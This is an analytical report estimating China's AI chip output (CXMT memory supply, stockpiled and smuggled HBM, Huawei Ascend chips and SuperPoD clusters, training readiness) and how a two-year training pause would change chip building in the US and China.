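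The actual number for 2026 may be well below 240,000. To reach it, CXMT would have needed to start almost 20,000 HBM wafers a month by July, which is hard to reconcile with reports of samples and small production runs that autumn. XMC may have contributed nothing, which alone would reduce the total in the worked example to about 208,000. Prices also suggest a shortage. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported a price of more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months.

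The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre. That shows strong demand, but it is only a plan, and many of the chips may arrive after 2026.

### SemiAnalysis's estimates and the assumption that matters most

Patel and colleagues forecast that China could make 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with Chinese HBM in 2026, based on about 2 million stacks from CXMT. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so these chips would need 32 to 38 million gigabytes, about the same as CXMT's 33 million in the worked example. The two estimates are not independent, because the worked example uses Epoch AI's wafer figures, which also come from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, both estimates are wrong.

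The most important assumption is how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. If CXMT's yield rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, its output would nearly triple. If Huawei got all of CXMT's HBM in 2028 instead of 65%, Huawei's supply would rise by about half. The number of wafers could vary much more. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for 500,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2028. If half of that capacity went to HBM, CXMT would devote 250,000 wafers a month to it instead of the forecast 100,000. If CXMT devoted no more wafers to HBM than in 2025, the number would be 5,000.

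CXMT has good commercial reasons to make little HBM. Ordinary DRAM is more profitable than HBM at current prices and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for CXMT's share sale in July 2026 does not mention HBM. About 70% of the planned spending was for production lines and DRAM technology upgrades, and the rest for DRAM research. Wang and colleagues still forecast a rapid rise in CXMT's HBM output because they expect the government to push the company towards HBM.

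The Chinese government could press CXMT to make more HBM, since state funds own a large part of the company. CXMT would also have plenty of wafers to redirect. Reuters' *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing* reports that its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month and that planned plants could take the total past 600,000. But to convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, CXMT would have to install equipment for the vertical connections between stacked chips and then raise its yields. A decision to convert lines halfway through a two-year pause might therefore add little HBM before the pause ended.

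### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them to Samsung, including 7 million shipped in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei had left for 2026. It assumes that each stack held 16 gigabytes and that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, for a total of 166 million gigabytes. Huawei used memory in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. Including memory lost to packaging failures, those chips took about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

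Epoch AI raises this estimate to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. If Huawei received 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had enough for another 130,000 chips. If new 910Cs with old Samsung memory appear in late 2027, that would suggest the stockpile was larger than Epoch AI thought.

### Smuggled HBM

Smuggling is harder to estimate. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying smugglers. It attributes revenue above the normal level to smuggling and converts that revenue to an amount of memory at $15 a gigabyte. This gives enough memory for about 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. Some of the extra revenue may be unrelated to smuggling, and smugglers may also use other suppliers.

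In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that a Shenzhen broker said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $170 a gigabyte. Epoch AI's figure of $15 a gigabyte is much closer to the earlier price. The broker's price includes the profit of every seller in the chain, so the distributors may have charged far less. But if they also raised their prices sharply, Epoch AI's method would overstate how much memory reached China in 2026.

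A tenfold price rise suggests that smugglers are not keeping up with demand. At $4,000 each, the four stacks in a 96-gigabyte 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the chip's September price. A company that can't get enough chips any other way might still find that worth paying.

Stan also reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules. Huawei plans to launch the chip in early 2027, so if the report is right, a forecast for that year based only on Chinese HBM would be too low. It would also mean that better enforcement of export rules could reduce Huawei's output even if CXMT met its targets.

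### Using ordinary memory instead

Huawei has already avoided part of the HBM shortage with the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of its expected 2026 output. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something like LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. The 950PR moves data only half as fast as the 910C, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be normal HBM.

Epoch AI's explanation of the 950PR's memory is more plausible than Huawei's description of it as its own kind of HBM. Tom's Hardware lists a card built on the chip as having 112 gigabytes of HBM. If this were true HBM, 750,000 cards would need 84 million gigabytes, more than twice all the Chinese HBM in the worked example. Taken literally, Huawei's label would imply that China had solved its HBM problem early in 2026.

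CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR. If a wafer holds three times as many gigabytes of LPDDR as HBM, the memory for 750,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips would take roughly 10,000 wafers a month, or about 3% of CXMT's capacity. Memory supply is therefore unlikely to stop Huawei from making more of these chips.

LPDDR's lower speed limits this approach. Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, or for running models on a large scale. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company intends to use more LPDDR. Those plans could change if the shortage lasts. New model designs might also need less memory speed, though they would help Nvidia too.

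### Why more memory would not close the gap

To test how much smuggling could matter, Epoch AI imagines that in 2028 Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM as it gets from Chinese makers. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The scenario is far beyond anything smugglers have managed. It would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which implies about 2.7 billion gigabytes. That is 13 times the stockpile from before the controls and, on Epoch AI's assumptions about Nvidia's purchases, roughly 40% of the world's HBM. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost around $300 billion or more.

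Even that much memory would leave Huawei far behind because Nvidia packs more computing power into its chips for each gigabyte. Epoch AI separates the two effects:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
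| Total computing power | about 200 | about 100 |
| Memory speed per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory speed | 71 | 32 |

The gap in usable HBM shrinks because CXMT moves more wafers to HBM and gets more working stacks from them. Meanwhile, Nvidia moves to much faster chips, while Huawei remains limited by SMIC's manufacturing process. In the smuggling test, Huawei has 11 times as much usable HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, which roughly matches Nvidia's supply. Its output is still about a ninth of Nvidia's because its chips provide a ninth as much computing power per gigabyte.

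These ratios are much larger than the 25-to-one gap in the two companies' total 2026 output because they leave out Huawei's foreign HBM and its 950PRs. Most of the fourfold difference between 25 to one in 2026 and 100 to one in 2028 comes from these exclusions rather than from Huawei falling further behind.

Nvidia's ninefold advantage per gigabyte is uncertain because it depends on a chip Nvidia has not yet released. Epoch AI assumes the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports gave a figure of about 1,000, and recent ones go as low as 192. With 1,000 gigabytes per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory. Its advantage per gigabyte would fall to a little over twofold, and the overall gap would be closer to 25 to one than 100 to one. Nvidia might get more memory in that case, for instance if a pause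 reduced other buyers' demand for HBM.

HBM would still limit how many chips Huawei could make in 2028, but each extra gigabyte would add much less computing power than it would at Nvidia. CXMT's forecast implies that about 1.1 million HBM wafers would go into finished chips during a two-year pause from January 2027, ten times as many as in 2026. For a longer pause, Epoch AI thinks CXMT's HBM capacity could grow tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030 if CXMT triples its DRAM capacity and uses more than 30% of it for HBM.

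If the forecast is right, CXMT should be starting about 45,000 HBM wafers a month by July 2027. HBM should then make up a noticeable part of its sales, and its stacks should appear in teardowns of new 950DTs. If CXMT is still only sending out samples, or Huawei's newest chips contain only Korean memory, the forecast is too high. A steep fall in the price of smuggled HBM would mean supply had improved, and teardowns could help show whether the memory came from CXMT or from smugglers.

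## Judging what Huawei's Ascend chips and clusters can do

In the 8-bit arithmetic that matters most for training, Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, and the faster schedule Huawei announced in September 2026 barely changes that. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory speed and 4-bit arithmetic, which matter more for running models. Ascend chips already process requests from DeepSeek's users on a large scale. There is much less evidence that they can train a frontier model from scratch. DeepSeek's next model would be the best test, but it is still only planned.

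### The chips compared

Huawei's latest figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Most of the Nvidia figures come from Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, but the H100's memory figures come from Nvidia. Speeds are in petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second).

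| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | About 5 | 13.5 | 279 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19–22 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | – | – | – |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 0.8 (16-bit) | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
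| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 96 or 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |

The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, so the table gives the 16-bit speed implied by Epoch AI's production totals. At that speed, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100. The newer 950, which has smaller logic dies, is equivalent to only 0.5.

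Comparisons of this kind are often wrong because they mix two ways of rating speed. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" speed, for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the values, which is usually double the ordinary "dense" speed. The 960DT and the H200 are equally fast on dense arithmetic. Tom's Hardware concludes that the 960DT will be half as fast because it lists the H200 at 4 petaflops, which seems to be the sparse figure. The table uses half of the same article's 8-bit figure for the B300 for this reason.

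Feynman's speed is unknown, but Epoch AI expects it to stack two layers of logic made on a 1.6 nm-class process. That would give it nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as the Ascend 970, which is due the same year.

The comparison also depends on price. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so the two would offer equal memory speed per dollar. At the September price of about $37,000, the 950DT offers about half as much memory speed per dollar as the B300 and about a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

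### Whether Huawei's new schedule shortens the lag

On 17 September, in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), Huawei moved the 960DT three quarters earlier, to the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR one quarter earlier, to the third quarter of that year. It still gives only a year, 2028, for the 970. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will stay three to four years behind uses the older schedule.

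One way to update that estimate is to find when Nvidia first sold a chip of similar speed:

lag = date of the Ascend chip − date of the first Nvidia chip that roughly matches it

| Measure | Ascend chip | Nvidia match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 960DT, early 2027 | H100, 2022 | More than 4 years |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 960PR, third quarter of 2027 | B200, late 2024 | Just under 3 years |
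| Memory speed | 960DT, early 2027 | B200, late 2024 | A little over 2 years |

Treating the 960PR as a match for the B200 at 4 bits is slightly generous, since it reaches only about 80% to 90% of the B200's speed. The 8-bit lag would have been about five years on the old schedule, so the new dates bring Huawei back towards Epoch AI's range rather than below it. Later chips don't narrow the gap much. The 970 will still be slower than a B200 at 8 bits. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, should pass the B300 of late 2025, but on Huawei's preliminary figures it will have less than half of Rubin's 8-bit speed. Three to four years therefore remains a fair summary of Huawei's lag, though it slightly understates the lag for training and overstates it for inference.

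The new dates affect one of Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have about 17.5 times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's best, which is the ratio of Rubin to the Ascend 950. Rubin has about nine times the speed of the 960DT and a little over four times that of the 960PR.

An early launch is also weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can make. The 960DT does twice the arithmetic of a 950DT but needs two or three times as much fast memory, depending on the version of the 950DT. If memory limits production, switching from the 96-gigabyte 950DT to the 960DT would cut the total arithmetic capacity Huawei can ship by a third. It would also cut the total memory speed by a fifth, because the 960DT moves less data per second for each gigabyte of memory.

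### Larger packages

Huawei's first way to compensate is to put more silicon in each chip. The 970 should be 3.6 times as fast as the 950 at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI expects the 970's manufacturing process to fit only 20% more transistors into each square millimetre, so the remaining factor of three must come from larger dies, more dies or better design. If it all came from more silicon, the 970 would need about 2,400 square millimetres of logic, or six dies the same size as the 950's two.

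Each added part is another chance for the package to fail. Suppose that 80% of packages with two logic dies and four memory stacks work, and that every part is equally likely to cause a failure. Each part then goes in successfully 96.4% of the time. With six logic dies and eight stacks, the success rate would be:

0.964¹⁴ ≈ 60%

A failed package would also waste three times as much good logic. These part counts are hypothetical, since Huawei hasn't published the 970's layout, but packaging losses would very likely rise with the real counts too.

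Larger packages don't add computing power per wafer either, because a chip with three times the silicon uses three times the wafer area. They help when memory is scarce, because they can pair more computing power with each gigabyte. They also reduce the number of chips that have to communicate. Nvidia is also moving to larger packages. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages 14 times the maximum size of a single die by 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

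### Clusters of thousands of chips

Huawei is closest to Nvidia in networking. Its "SuperPoDs" join hundreds or thousands of chips on one fast network, while Nvidia joins 72 in a rack. The totals in the table are the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

| System | Chips | 8-bit speed (exaflops) | Link speed per chip (TB/s, one way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.3 (16-bit) | 0.4 |
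| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Atlas 950, maximum size | 8,192 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Atlas 960E, maximum size | 4,096 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Huawei says that it has deployed more than 1,000 of the older 910C systems and that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware points out that the Atlas 950 Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 AI chips, an eighth of the maximum of 8,192. That system would do about four-fifths as much arithmetic as one Rubin rack, so headlines about the maximum size are a poor guide to what customers have.

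The link speeds are also less comparable than they look. Any chip in an Nvidia rack can send data to any other at full speed, even when all 72 send at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a full SuperPoD. The 1 TB/s figure is how fast a chip can send data into this network. Data for a distant chip then passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Nvidia's speed also drops steeply, from 900 GB/s inside a Blackwell rack to 100 GB/s outside it, but programmers know exactly where the drop occurs. Huawei has not published how fast data can move between the two halves of a SuperPoD, which would be the most useful single number for judging it.

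This design suits the many current models that consist of hundreds of "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few process each piece of text. When the experts are spread over many chips, each chip stores less and the chips exchange huge numbers of tiny messages, so the bandwidth of any one link matters less.

Huawei's evidence for the benefit to training is a simulation. It says that communication takes over 40% of training time in clusters built from eight-chip servers, and that building a 100,000-chip cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips would raise efficiency 2.75 times. These numbers fit together badly. If communication takes a share c of the time, removing all of it speeds up the run by:

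1 ÷ (1 − c)

If communication takes 40% of the time, the gain is only 1.67 times. A gain of 2.75 times would require communication to take 64% of the time, or some other improvement that Huawei does not describe.

Large networks use a lot of electricity, partly because signals between racks travel as light. Huawei says that new optical parts in the Atlas 960E replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. That is a real improvement, but it also shows how much power the conventional design uses to move data. Weaker chips also increase electricity use, because it takes more of them to do the same work. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips may accept the higher electricity use.

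More parts also mean more failures. Huawei claims that an Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time. A 100,000-chip run would need about 25 of them, and if they failed independently, all 25 would be working 95% of the time. With a million chips, the largest cluster Huawei advertises, all of the units would be working about 61% of the time. Operators can keep spares and restart from saved copies of the model, but each interruption delays the run.

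Morgan Stanley's analysts think packaging, rack design and optical networks are narrowing Huawei's gap with Nvidia, according to Inc. Russia. That seems right for inference, but judging whether it's also true for training requires measurements that Huawei hasn't released.

### Stacked logic from 2030

Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between logic dies stacked on top of each other. Dense copper connections join the dies, so some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing a die. Huawei says that its first phone chip built this way, in 2026, had 54% higher transistor density, used 41% less power and reached a 13% higher peak clock speed. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031.

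Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend until the 990, in 2030. A phone chip is small and gives off about 10 watts, while an AI chip gives off hundreds, and a second layer makes that heat harder to remove. Yield is the other obstacle. If a factory bonds untested dies, both have to work:

| Die | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-die stack |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
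| Largest AI die, 800 mm² | 12% | About 1% |

Testing dies before bonding them would avoid most of this loss, though every failed bond would then waste two good dies. China can still import most of the bonding machines, and the memory maker YMTC already uses a similar technique for storage chips. Storage chips tolerate defects better and run cooler than AI chips, so YMTC's experience only partly applies.

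A folded chip contains two layers of silicon, so it needs roughly twice the wafer area of a flat one. LogicFolding could make each Ascend much faster and more efficient, but SMIC's wafer supply will still limit Huawei. A two-year pause from January 2027 would end before LogicFolding reached the Ascend line. A five-year pause would include the first two years of folded Ascend chips, if Huawei keeps to its schedule.

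### Can Ascend chips train frontier models?

The best-known evidence against Ascend chips is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. This account comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources. The attempt involved older chips and software, so it is good evidence of how hard the switch was in 2025 but weaker evidence about the 950DT.

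In February 2026, some articles said that the Chinese company Zhipu had trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Ascend chips. Zhipu said in its launch post that the model could run on Ascend and several other Chinese chips, which is a claim about inference. Unless Zhipu publishes a training record that names the chips, GLM-5 shouldn't count as proof that Ascend can train a frontier model.

In 2025, Huawei researchers reported training the company's 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30% of the chips' peak speed. Ascend chips can therefore train large models, at least when Huawei's own engineers do the work. The report doesn't establish that an outside laboratory could do the same, or that the method would work with tens of thousands of chips.

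A smaller test followed in June 2026. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had adjusted all of the model's weights. The claim is plausible as far as memory is concerned, because training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 26 terabytes for this model, and the chips had 128 terabytes in total. But post-training starts from a model that has already been pre-trained, and it usually takes far less computing power than pre-training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

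DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs. The Straits Times says that the chips are for running DeepSeek's models, and that leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training. The plan is therefore weak evidence of confidence in Ascend for training, although it is sometimes cited as such. The laboratories' reliance on Nvidia doesn't prove that Ascend can't train models, since a laboratory that already has Nvidia chips and working software would have good reason to keep using them. On paper, the 160,000 chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, so DeepSeek could try to use some of them for a large training run.

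DeepSeek seems to want to train on Ascend. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei engineers are working in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek hopes to start training on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the model to be trained as V5. The headline of 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek工程師參與華為晶片設計 訓練環節徹底「去輝達化」* announces a complete break with Nvidia in training, but the article says tests are still under way. All three articles describe intentions, and they may share a source.

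According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei says tests of the Ascend 950DT have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to begin training on it in 2027. For a pause that begins in January 2027, it seems reasonable to assume that China can train large models on Ascend chips with considerable effort and lower efficiency, and to treat smooth training on 100,000 chips as unproven.

### What the software could learn during a pause

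CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. It includes the routines that multiply matrices, move data and divide work between chips. Nvidia's software is better largely because leading laboratories have spent years running demanding work on it and reporting what broke. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, especially while they are short of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 should make this easier, since it supports the style of programming that CUDA uses.

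Inference alone can drive fast progress. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek updated DeepInfer, its software for running models. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that each 950DT went from generating 2,469 tokens (pieces of words) a second to about 6,800. Part of the gain came from spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32. A 950DT now generates tokens at about 30% of the speed of Nvidia's GB200 and processes requests at about a third of Blackwell's speed. On paper, measured in H100-equivalents, it is worth about a fifth of a Blackwell chip, so that measure understates its performance on this model.

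The figures come from DeepSeek itself and cover one model, which it designed with these chips in mind. They are still better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the software already serves large numbers of real users, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. DeepSeek has also published the software, so other companies can build on it.

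Much of this would help training. A model in training first processes text much as it does when answering a request, so it can use many of the same routines for arithmetic and communication. 聯合新聞網 reports that DeepSeek now has fast Ascend versions of every training routine it wrote in TileLang, a programming language that works across different makes of chip. But Exame notes that DeepSeek measured its communication software on an experimental, hand-tuned system, and that component tests don't show how well a whole training run would go.

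Training also has less room for improvement. If Ascend clusters already reach 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for Pangu, raising that to 40% would make training a third faster. No software update could repeat the 2.75-fold gain, because that would require running at more than 80% of peak.

Inference is least informative about problems that appear only when a whole cluster works on one task for weeks. If one group of 64 chips fails while serving users, the other groups keep working, but in a training run thousands of chips may have to wait for the slowest one. A single undetected calculation error can also spread through the model being trained. Engineers also need to learn whether low-precision arithmetic stays stable over trillions of tokens and how quickly they can restart a run after a fault.

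A pause might not block all of this experience. If it limited only the total operations in a run, engineers could still use a huge cluster for a short time. Take the example threshold of 7 × 10²⁵ operations and 100,000 Ascend 950DTs running at 30% of their peak:

7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 2.3 million seconds, or 27 days

A run of almost a month would be long enough to expose congestion, common hardware faults and many software bugs. It would not show whether the cluster could finish a run several times longer, or whether a much larger model would keep learning properly to the end. Nvidia's customers would also be unable to make such runs, but they would start with years of experience from earlier ones.

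DeepSeek's V5 could settle some of this before or soon after a pause began. The most useful evidence would be a technical report that gave the number of Ascend chips, the length of the pre-training run, the share of peak speed the chips achieved and how often the run stopped. If DeepSeek released V5 without naming its training chips, or went back to Nvidia partway through training, the case for Ascend as a frontier training chip would be much weaker.

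## Working out how a pause changes chip building in each country

A two-year training-only pause would probably have little effect on how many AI chips either country builds. Chinese factories would gain nothing from it directly, and American companies could switch most of their training chips to serving customers. Changes to export rules during the pause could have a larger effect. No study has measured how a training pause affects chip building, so these judgements are inferences from company accounts, contracts and industry forecasts.

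### Separating the pause from the passage of time

The simplest assumption is that a pause has no effect on chip building. Stopping a training run in California does not increase CXMT's HBM output, raise SMIC's yield or speed up work on a Chinese EUV machine. A pause can change chip output only through something factories depend on, such as orders, money, equipment, skilled people or export rules.

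These effects are easy to confuse with growth that would have happened anyway. In the CXMT forecast used earlier, chips finished in 2026 use about 111,000 HBM wafers, and chips finished in 2028 use about 726,000 without a pause. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pause led Beijing to make CXMT process another 10,000 HBM wafers a month, raising the 2028 figure to 846,000. Someone comparing 2026 with 2028 would attribute 735,000 extra wafers to the pause, although it caused only 120,000 of them. With 2026 yields and chip designs, those 120,000 wafers would supply memory for about 225,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the computing power likely to be in China in January 2027.

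The effects on the two countries combine as follows:

US lead with the pause ÷ US lead without it = (US stock with ÷ US stock without) ÷ (Chinese stock with ÷ Chinese stock without)

If a pause left the American stock 10% smaller and the Chinese stock 5% larger, the lead would be 0.90 ÷ 1.05 = 86% of what it would otherwise have been. If both stocks were 10% smaller, the lead would not change.

### How much American computing power goes to training

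The best data on this come from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving paying customers, down from as much as 44% a year earlier, and up to 7% went on free users. At least 66% went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

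A pause would not stop all of that research and development. Anthropic's own use of Claude is inference, which could continue. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) point out that companies also run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Much of this work would fall below the threshold.

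Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta. A deliberately high estimate of the share of American compute that a pause would free is therefore:

50% of world compute ÷ 72% held by the United States × 66% for development × 50% for the largest runs ≈ 23%

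This assumes that the other four developers split their compute as Anthropic does, that all their chips are in the United States, and that the largest runs take half of development compute, the most that "a minority" could mean. The five developers' share has probably risen since 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. That could add a few percentage points.

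If nobody had another use for the freed chips, orders would at first fall by more than 23%, because companies could use those chips instead of buying new ones. For a stock that would otherwise grow 2.5 times in a year, the calculation is:

fall in first-year orders = 23% × 2.5 ÷ (2.5 − 1) ≈ 38%

After this adjustment, orders would be 23% lower than without a pause, and so would the American stock when the pause ended.

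But companies could use the chips for inference instead. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as one shared resource and that customers want more than it can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the company already schedules training around peak hours, so moving chips from training to inference would not be new to it. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

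Serving customers is also profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. If it had moved all its development compute to serving them, it would have had 3.5 times as much serving capacity and needed only about $2 per dollar of compute to match its actual revenue. It might well have had to cut prices to attract enough customers, but it had a lot of room to do so.

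Rental prices suggest that the market could absorb a large increase in capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which models do long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Even so, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Sees Biggest Fall In 22 Months* reports that rents for Nvidia's B300 chip have risen more than 60% since its release. Customers have reportedly signed new contracts for older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. Some of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in making demand look strong.

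The main uncertainty is whether demand would keep growing if models stopped improving. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue barely grew between September and November, largely because customers were disappointed by its newest model. If a disappointing model can stall revenue, a long period with no new frontier models might do the same. But if a pause bound every developer, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and they would still be finding uses for the models they had.

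### What happened to chip spending during the 2026 delays

The training delays at OpenAI in September and Anthropic in November are a small test of how a pause affects chip orders, and no order is known to have been cancelled because of them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed both a training delay over security concerns and computing agreements worth up to $807 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus* later put the company's commitments at $900.9 billion. Anthropic also spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

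Suppliers kept expanding too. Shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But buyers had ordered those chips well before the delays, so suppliers' commitments for later years are better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to 25 October. Most of the increase was for multi-year memory purchases. About $203 billion of the total is for the fiscal year that begins in late January 2027, which would be the first year of a pause starting that month.

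NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion next quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the quarter just ended. Because next quarter has an extra week, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after growing 20% the quarter before. Nvidia beat its last forecast by 7%, so this one may also be too low. The forecast shows no fall in orders, but it doesn't rule out a small effect from the delays.

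The strongest evidence of a coming slowdown is that SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of world spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, described the reasons as slower growth at leading laboratories, tighter financing and data-centre delays linked to elections, but he doubted that they justified such large cuts. None of the reasons is a training pause, although delays could contribute to slower growth at the laboratories. SemiAnalysis still expects spending in 2030 to be more than double its 2026 level.

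The forecast without a pause should include those cuts, so a 28% shortfall in 2028 would not be evidence that a pause had reduced spending.

The 2026 delays are a weak guide to a long pause. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) says that Anthropic's delay would last at least six weeks and might help the company by letting it concentrate on earning money from existing models. A company that expects to resume training in January has no reason to cancel its chip orders for 2028, but it might do so if it thought large runs would be banned for years.

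Contracts would slow any cuts. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so cutting orders in January 2027 would mostly affect deliveries in 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can't leave most of its largest agreements unless the supplier breaks them. The main exception is an agreement with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Ending it wouldn't reduce the American stock of chips, because SpaceXAI could rent the chips to someone else, but SpaceXAI might buy fewer afterwards.

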